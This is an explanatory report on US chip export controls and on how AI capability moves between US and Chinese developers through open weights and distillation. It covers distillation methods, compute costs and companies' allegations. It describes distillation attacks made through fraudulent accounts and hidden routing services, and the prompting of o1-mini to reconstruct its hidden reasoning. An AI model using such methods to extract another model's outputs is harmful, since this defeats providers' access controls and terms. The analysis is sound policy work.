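# Open Weights and Distillation: How AI Capabilities Cross Between the US and Chinese Stacks Despite Chip Controls

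## What chip controls do, and how capability can travel without chips

Since October 2022, the United States has used export rules and licences to restrict the sale to China of the advanced chips on which companies train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. These chip controls target one input to AI, computing power (compute), which developers measure in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs.

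AI capability can also move between countries after the computing is done. A developer can publish a finished model for anyone to download, and a company can train its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. Both happen between the United States and China, even as each country builds its own stack of chips, cloud services, models and applications that work together. People disagree about how much these transfers weaken the chip controls, and following the dispute requires some knowledge of how models are made.

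### How developers make a model and sell its use

A language model, the main kind of AI at issue, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Almost everything it can do depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. There may be hundreds of billions of these numbers, or more. They are stored as a large file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable machines or train it further to change its behavior.

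Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers also measure training data in tokens, and customers usually pay by the token.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds trillions of tokens, many of them from internet text, to a model whose weights start as random numbers. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of language, fact and computer code but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Later stages train it to do so. One of the most important is reinforcement learning, in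 which the model makes many attempts at a task and a person, another model or an automatic check, such as running the code, scores them. The training program then adjusts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that these later stages typically took much less compute than pretraining. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the later stages' share has grown, but training a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) still takes an enormous amount of compute.

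Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but answering hundreds of millions of people takes a lot, and Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already used most AI compute. Many developers keep their weights private and sell inference through an API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends a request over the internet, and the provider's servers run the model and return text, so the customer never holds the weights.

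### Why governments chose chips

Building an AI model takes people, data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, compared these four inputs as possible points of control and rated compute highest on every criterion.

Data and algorithms are easy to copy once they are public, and removing a paper from its original source does not remove the copies people have downloaded. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control them. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Computing power that one party is using is unavailable to anyone else, and whoever possesses a chip can shut others out, in the last resort by unplugging it.

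Chips are also easy to count, and engineers can measure their speed, memory and how fast they pass data to one another. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because a big data centre can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need heavy cooling and power equipment.

The supply of advanced chips also depends on very few companies. In figures from 2020 to 2023 collected by Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. One Dutch company, ASML, built all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Those shares may have changed, but according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), published in December,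 still only a few companies can make such chips, and the high-bandwidth memory the chips need is scarce.

Chip controls are enforceable because training and serving an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of the restricted chips. A few smuggled boxes are not enough for a frontier training run, so the controls can still limit the total supply even if some chips get through.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability needs, that some dangerous specialised models need little compute to begin with, and that an embargo gives a country a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. They also called training compute only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

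### The US controls from 2022 to January 2026

Before 2022, Washington mostly restricted named companies. The first Trump administration put the telecoms maker Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which many exports need a licence. In 2020 the administration extended US rules to any firm that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the policy from these measures to controls on whole classes of technology.

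In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

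The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the rules three weeks later, on 7 October. They covered chips that exceeded 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Most applications to send such chips to China faced a "presumption of denial", which in practice came close to a ban. The rules also applied to foreign-made chips and restricted the American equipment and expertise that Chinese factories would need to make their own. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a cascade of controls, first on chips, then on the tools for making chips, and then on the components for making those tools.

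The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses among the uses that officials wanted the controls to hinder. Kendler, the assistant secretary who briefed industry, repeated Sullivan's phrase about the lead in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) and called it the aim of the measures. Analysts at CSIS read the controls as an attempt to "dramatically slow, if not freeze" Chinese development. Sullivan's sentence referred to a lead in foundational technologies, with chips as his example. A lead in AI was supposed to follow, and most of the later argument about the controls is about whether it does.

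The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, so the company made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to stay under one of the two thresholds. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS closed the gap by measuring a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. Nvidia then made the H20, a weaker chip tuned for inference. In 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the list.

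In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world's countries into three tiers for chip exports. Unusually for an export rule, it covered trained models as well as hardware, restricting Chinese access to the weights of the most advanced closed-weight US models. The second Trump administration rescinded the rule within months.

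The Trump administration both tightened and loosened the controls in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that even the H20 would need a special licence (Caixin Global, 2025). In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that deliveries would resume, and in August BIS approved the sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200 in return for a 25% payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip.

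The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the licensing terms in January 2026. It moved applications for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the chip's total processing performance was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was within a set limit. Total processing performance is, roughly, trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The 2022 threshold is equivalent to 4,800 on that scale (300 times 16). A chip with more than four times the processing performance that once all but guaranteed refusal can therefore now win a licence, though American developers have since moved on to faster chips.

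Several conditions came with the change:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export.
- The exporter must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

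Chinese companies that wanted the same chips for sites outside China still faced a presumption of denial. (In November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the Commerce Department also began to require licences for large-scale computing that data centres anywhere sell to Chinese companies.)

The stated aim had also changed. The rule was meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capability did not exceed that of the United States, rather than to secure the largest possible lead. In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

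### A finished model is a file, and its answers are text

All these rules govern hardware or access to it, except for one clause of the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule. Training a model requires the hardware, but the resulting model can be copied and used elsewhere.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A million of its answers, at a thousand tokens each, come to a billion tokens, or roughly four gigabytes of plain English text, about the size of a film on a DVD. Both can be sent over the internet, with no physical shipment for customs officers to inspect.

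Sastry and colleagues scored the trained model alongside the inputs and rated it low on detectability and quantifiability, the properties that made compute attractive to regulate. They noted that individual copies can run on relatively little compute and that people can share the weights over the internet. They saw this as a reason to regulate early, at the training stage, while there is still something large and visible to regulate. That works reasonably well against a developer that has to train everything from scratch, but much less well against one that can obtain what someone else's training run has produced.

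One way capability can travel is through open weights. A model's owner posts its weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them, whether or not the owner has also published the training data and code. Recipients get the whole model, and the owner cannot see what they do with it or practically recall the copies. Chinese and American developers can therefore build on each other's releases.

The other way is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another, the teacher. The technique is old and mostly uncontroversial, and companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms on which the teacher's owner sells access, and US providers call this a distillation attack. The practice drew wide public attention in early 2025, when OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek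 had trained on its models' outputs. A distiller gets the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so it still needs its own base model and the compute to train it.

The two channels differ mainly in who initiates the transfer. With open weights, the owner chooses to publish the model, and a government that objects can at least address the companies subject to its laws. In distillation, the receiver acts first, buying a model's outputs or getting them through false accounts and middlemen, while the owner tries to distinguish it from many ordinary customers. A developer can also combine the channels by downloading a published base model, training it on outputs bought from a better one, and publishing the result, which makes what it took from one company available to everyone.

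The receiver still needs chips to run a downloaded model for many users or to train a student model. But it can avoid much of the expense of discovering how to make the model good, and that expense was a large part of what the controls were supposed to impose.

The United States has much more AI hardware than China. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, argues for sanctions on Chinese laboratories. It cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States held about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China held 14%. The article also reports that Chinese models have been only about seven months behind American ones, on average, since 2023, and contends that distillation undercuts the chip controls "at the software layer". The wide compute gap and the small model gap don't by themselves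 establish that distillation is responsible, because Chinese engineers may get more out of each chip, the count may miss smuggled chips, and extra compute may add less capability than its price suggests.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated that the US lead over China was six to nine months in July 2026 and could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese firms had not distilled US models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By his estimate, distillation has halved the US lead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, however, and was calling for tighter export controls. The longer lead is also a guess, since nobody can observe what would have happened without distillation.

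Officials meant the controls to turn a lead in chips into a lead in AI. It is uncertain how well this still works, now that some model weights are free to download and the outputs of the best models are on sale. The answer depends on how much a country short of chips can get from other people's models and how much it still has to compute for itself.

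## How distillation copies a capability

Distillation began as a way for companies to compress their own models, and the name now covers several methods. They differ in what the student's developer needs from the teacher: its full set of probabilities, its finished answers, the reasoning behind them, or only a score. A competitor who buys API access can get only some of these.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

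*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google, described the original technique, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. The paper started with programs that sort images or sounds into categories by giving each category a probability. The probabilities of the wrong categories are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance for a carrot. An ordinary training label, such as "BMW", leaves this out. A student that trains on all the teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, therefore learns more from each example.

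A confident teacher puts almost all of its probability on one answer, which makes the rest hard to learn from. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by adding a temperature, T. A network first computes a raw score (a logit, z) for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a language model continuing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris", "Lyon" and "banana" logits of 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, so a student would learn little about Lyon being a more sensible mistake than banana. At T = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%.

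The student then trains at the same high temperature on a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a language model, the loss at each token is:

L = (1 − λ) × [−log q₁(c)] + λ × T² × [−Σₐ p_T(a) log q_T(a)]

Here p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the subscript gives the temperature. The first bracket is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the student gives a high probability to c, the token that comes next in the text. The second bracket is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's for every candidate token a. The weight λ sets the balance between them. A higher temperature weakens the learning signal from the soft targets by a factor of about T², so multiplying by T² restores it.

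In one of the 2015 tests, a large network made 67 errors reading handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its general tendency to choose "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

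A language model provides a target like this at every token, across its whole vocabulary. Developers can use distillation during pretraining, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Apple, lists Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families that distillation has improved. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token, so the student is corrected on the mistakes it actually makes. According to *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026), the developers of Gemini and of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, both use this variant.

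### Training on the teacher's text

A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can still send it a large set of prompts, discard the bad answers and fine-tune the student on the rest, which means continuing its training on a small, chosen body of data. In the formula above, the teacher's probability becomes 1 for the token it wrote and 0 for all the others. The student learns less from each example, but a token the teacher picks 70% of the time will turn up in about 70% of its answers, so a large enough collection still reflects the teacher's probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that "synthetic data" is a better name for most of what people now call distillation.

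Learning only that the answer to a hard olympiad question is 12 does little to help a student model solve the next one. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this reasoning trace (or chain of thought) includes the false starts and checks that led to the answer. A student trained on these traces learns to produce such working itself.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The team fine-tuned the smaller models on about 800,000 examples. For about 600,000 of these, a partly trained version of R1 attempted each problem several times, and the team kept only the correct attempts that were easy to read and didn't mix languages. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and included some of the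 data used to train DeepSeek's earlier model V3.

DeepSeek owned its teacher and could read every trace. OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model, o1, when it released the model in September 2024. About ten weeks later, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), by a team centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reported training a student on o1's outputs anyway. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), the team prompted o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, to expand its visible summaries into full chains of reasoning. They then fine-tuned a Qwen mathematics model with 72 billion parameters, or weights, on tens of thousands of these chains.

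The student solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition. That was one more than OpenAI's o1-preview, the model that the paper's title said the student had surpassed. *Scaling of Search and Learning* pointed out that the student had not surpassed its actual teacher, o1-mini, which solved 21.

The Shanghai team also tested whether training on mathematical reasoning would change how a model handled other tasks. They picked about 5,000 of the o1 answers, translated them into Chinese with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in the two languages to fine-tune a general-purpose Qwen model. Its answers became more thorough, and its scores on two sets of open-ended questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. But it gained no factual knowledge, and its score on a test of general facts in Chinese fell from 69.1 to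 62.7, with small drops on two other factual tests.

### Using the teacher as a judge

In reinforcement learning, a program can score a model's attempts at arithmetic or code, but an essay or a legal memo needs a judge, and a stronger model can be that judge. The developer sends this teacher model the student's answer with a list of criteria and gets back a score. Alternatively, the developer collects many of the teacher's verdicts and trains a separate reward model to predict them, and then no longer needs to query the teacher.

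Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek's own V3 to compare answers. They asked it four times which of two answers to the same question was better, shuffling the order of the answers, and averaged the results. They kept only the pairs with a clear difference and trained a reward model on 66,000 of them.

R1's training shows how scores become learning. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer i with score rᵢ receives an advantage:

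Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the right answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are the same and there is no difference to learn from. That is one reason to fine-tune a weak student on a teacher's traces first, so that it gets some answers right when its own trial and error begins.

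When a teacher model judges a student model's attempts, the student learns from those attempts and doesn't have to copy the teacher's wording. But the student's developer has to generate the attempts on its own chips.

### What an API gives away

Interconnects states that matching probabilities is impossible through the APIs of closed models because those APIs do not expose the necessary information. The other forms of distillation need only text, which providers sell.

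| Form of distillation | What the developer needs from the teacher | Through a closed model's API | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every candidate token | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Finished answers | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | The full working | Only where the provider shows it | Yes |
| Teacher as judge | Scores or preferences | Yes | Yes |

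Access to reasoning traces is contested. Google at first showed users Gemini's traces and then hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Customers may still see a summary, and Anthropic has tested how much a student model loses by learning from summaries instead of full traces. People can also try to trick a model into revealing its reasoning, or ask it to reconstruct that reasoning, as the Shanghai team did. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a policy commentary from July, found no evidence that distillers were obtaining full private reasoning chains or token probabilities from US providers.

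Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can read every output probability and reasoning trace, so a student may learn more per example from a somewhat weaker open model than from a stronger closed one.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

A developer that already has a good base model could skip the teacher and let the model learn to reason by trial and error, as R1 did. Guo and colleagues compared this approach with distillation, using two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, at 512 attempts per step, for a total of over 5 million attempts. They fine-tuned the other on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

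| Test (% correct) | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy won every test and came within about ten points of its 671-billion-parameter teacher. Guo and colleagues concluded that a small model relying on large-scale reinforcement learning needs enormous computing power and may still not match a distilled one.

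The experiment tried only one reinforcement learning recipe, and a better one might narrow the gap. The distilled copy also benefited from all the reinforcement learning used to train R1. The conditions were close to a best case for distillation, since DeepSeek had complete reasoning traces from its own model and could check the answers. A developer who has only a closed model's summaries of its reasoning should expect weaker results.

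### What a student costs

Busbridge and colleagues split the compute used in distillation into training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. A company that distils a competitor's model pays to train its own student and pays API fees to run the teacher, but it avoids almost all the cost of training the teacher.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, roughly 2 to compute the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. (For long texts the true figure is somewhat higher.) Take 800,000 examples, assume an average of 8,000 tokens each, and train a 32-billion-parameter student on them once:

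800,000 × 8,000 = 6.4 billion tokens

6 × 32 billion × 6.4 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training runs at 40% of that speed, the job takes under 900 H100-hours. A cluster of 512 H100s would finish in less than two hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, the job would cost less than $2,000.

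DeepSeek's real examples were shorter, averaging 5,355 tokens, but the team trained on them two or three times. That works out to 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, still under 2,000 H100-hours.

The teacher's text can easily cost more than the training. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 6.4 billion tokens cost $64,000, not counting answers the developer buys and then rejects. But the developer can reuse the text for each new student. A former Alibaba engineer described the attraction as getting repeated use out of one expensive query, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report from November.

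These figures exclude the compute used to pretrain the base model. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that works out to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.4 million H100-hours on the same assumptions, about 2,800 times the compute of the distillation run. Distillation takes little compute only for a developer that already has a strong base model, whether it pretrained the model or downloaded it.

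A student's performance depends on the quality of its base model. DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models on the same data, and the resulting students scored 28.9% on AIME with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion.

Distillation saves compute mainly because the follower doesn't have to repeat the teacher's training. DeepSeek spent 147,000 H800-hours on R1's reinforcement learning and data, about 170 times what the student's training took in the example. The H800 computes as fast as the H100. The R1 figure excludes pretraining its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens and any failed experiments, which a follower can partly avoid because it knows that the approach works.

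Busbridge and colleagues tested whether a developer could also save compute on pretraining by distilling from the start, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When a teacher was already available, training the student to match its probabilities worked better than ordinary pretraining up to a compute threshold that rose with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary pretraining did as well or better. If the developer also had to train the teacher, and wanted only one student, distillation was the worse choice. Distillation therefore doesn't lower the overall cost of a capability, since someone still has to pay for the teacher. The experiments also relied on the teacher's full probabilities, which customers of a closed model don't get.

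### Where imitation stops

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that the gains can be narrow. The Berkeley team fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters had missed their errors.

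The same team found that narrow imitation worked. Training on about 100,000 general ChatGPT outputs did not improve a student model's accuracy on questions about Wikipedia topics, but training on 6,000 examples of that kind of question brought a student close to ChatGPT's level. Moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data, and the team advised open-source developers to work on better base models.

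R1's students fit this pattern fairly well, although they appear to contradict it. DeepSeek used almost 30 times as many tokens as the largest Berkeley run, checked the reasoning answers for correctness and started from much stronger base models. It also concentrated on a few skills, with mathematics and code making up about 92% of the tokens. The tests in the comparison covered mathematics, science and programming. A student model learns the skills its developer's prompts cover, so copying a frontier model's full range of skills would take an enormous and varied set of prompts. AsiaOne likewise says distillation can preserve selected skills but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

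In 2026, Tang and Yang looked more closely at what distillation loses by testing knowledge and skill separately. The knowledge was a set of invented tables that map pairs of digits to random digits, so no model could guess it. The skill was combining several look-ups in a branching order. They gave some teachers extra tables and others the branching skill, then distilled each teacher on-policy into a student that had neither.

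Students of the skilled teachers solved 79.1% of problems with unseen branching patterns, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the knowledgeable teachers answered only 13.1% of single questions about the new tables, and 0.5% of questions that combined several. On real tests, distillation raised mathematics scores by about 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

The type of loss is part of the explanation. The usual on-policy loss, reverse KL, weights each possible token by the probability the student gives it, so a fact the student would never guess hardly counts. When Tang and Yang weighted tokens by the teacher's probability instead (forward KL), much of the factual learning came back. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text has the same effect here because the teacher chose the tokens, so it can pass on facts too. But these are mainly facts that appear in the collected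 answers, as the Berkeley team saw with its Wikipedia questions.

Reasoning transfers better than knowledge, but students don't copy it faithfully. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave R1 and its six students reasoning problems that people had also been timed solving. R1 wrote longer traces for the problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.34 for the students, compared with 0.53 for ordinary versions of the same models that hadn't been distilled from R1. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the ordinary versions, which makes them more expensive to run.

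The distilled models averaged 90.0% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary versions and 97.2% for R1. On commonsense judgements about causes, they reached only 67.1%, barely above the ordinary versions' 64.8% and far below R1's 88.9%. Most of the ordinary versions were not the exact models that DeepSeek had started from, so the experiment can't show precisely what distillation changed, but it does suggest that the students learned to write at length without learning when that is useful.

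Distillation can also fail in more basic ways. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled models generalise less well than their teachers, so one that has learned 5 − 2 = 3 may fail on 3 + 2 = 5. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined student models that, after distillation, got questions wrong that they had previously got right. Some had taken on the teacher's overconfidence, while others kept correcting themselves and never settled on an answer.

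Busbridge and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the teacher's probabilities became too hard for the student to match. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, call this the "Gap Curse" and try to solve it by adapting the teacher to the student. A distiller can adapt an open-weight model this way, but not one it reaches through an API.

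The student also depends on what its teacher can do. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), problems that the teacher cannot solve drop out of the training data. Huang and colleagues warned in 2024 that heavy use of distillation would leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs and short of researchers able to make their own.

Still, a student can surpass its teacher. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems on a single attempt, but given 64 attempts it solves 90.0% at least once. A developer who keeps only the correct attempts can train a student on better work than the teacher's average. Selecting them requires an answer key or an automatic check, which is easy to arrange in mathematics and programming but hard in most other work. Some of the student models trained by Busbridge and colleagues reached a lower loss than their teachers.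 In a commercial example from the newsletter Interconnects, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. The newsletter's view is that this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus.

To go much further, a student has to learn from its own attempts. Interconnects points out that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's outputs cannot replace them. Guo and colleagues had trained students very successfully by imitation, but they also expected that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

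## The evidence of distillation between US and Chinese developers

Most of the public evidence that Chinese developers distil US models comes from the companies that sell access to those models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see which accounts send requests and what they ask for, but they usually can't see what a customer does with the answers. Even if they prove that a developer collected millions of outputs, they haven't proved that it trained a particular released model on them. Public accusations often conflate these two claims.

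### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and said that it rivalled or beat leading US products at a fraction of the cost. Technology stocks tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion in a day. That week, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had seen people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. According to The Decoder, Microsoft told OpenAI, and the two companies blocked the accounts.

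Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the link to DeepSeek was tentative. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was more definite. He told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but didn't describe it. OpenAI said only that it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and declined to give details, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Bloomberg's questions.

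In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. Mahmood (2026) cited this finding a year later in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his testimony to the same committee for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He added that V3, the DeepSeek model underlying R1, often identifies itself as ChatGPT, which he took as a sign of how much distillation had occurred.

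A model can pick up that habit without anyone deliberately distilling ChatGPT, because people have posted so many of ChatGPT's answers online. DeepSeek gave this explanation later in 2025. It said it had pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text written by OpenAI's models. But it said some of the web pages contained a significant number of those models' answers, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly.

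DeepSeek's most direct reply came during the peer review of its R1 paper. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Outsiders cannot check this claim because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. DeepSeek's two statements also cover only V3's pretraining and R1's reasoning examples, not the data used to fine-tune V3, some of which DeepSeek reused for R1.

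The early collection may have been small. Mahmood, a critic of DeepSeek, thinks its researchers probably used a few accounts to generate a few thousand samples, which is hard to reconcile with the "large amount of data" in Bloomberg's report. A few thousand good reasoning traces could help a model start learning by trial and error, but they would not replace the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek says it did.

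OpenAI made fuller allegations in a memo to the House Select Committee on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US laboratories' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). An internal review had found that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees were reaching OpenAI's models through outside routing services that hid the source of the requests. The employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers, and said that most of the distillation it saw came from China and some from Russia.

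In other parts of the memo that Mahmood quotes, OpenAI said it had seen similar activity from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories. It said some of them were using its models to filter training data and to stand in for human raters, as a teacher model can in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

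The memo is better evidence than anything OpenAI offered in 2025, because it links accounts to DeepSeek staff. But press reports on the memo don't include the number of accounts or requests, and outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for the link. The memo also mainly concerns what DeepSeek did after R1 came out.

### Google's and Anthropic's counts

Google published a report on distillation on the same day as OpenAI's memo. Lawfare mentions one attack described in the report, which involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Mahmood lists Google among the US companies that have accused Chinese firms of distillation, but Lawfare does not say who was behind this attack.

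Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much larger figures. Anthropic had found over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the public argument, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

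In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave counts for five of them.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Developer | Exchanges | Period |
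|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
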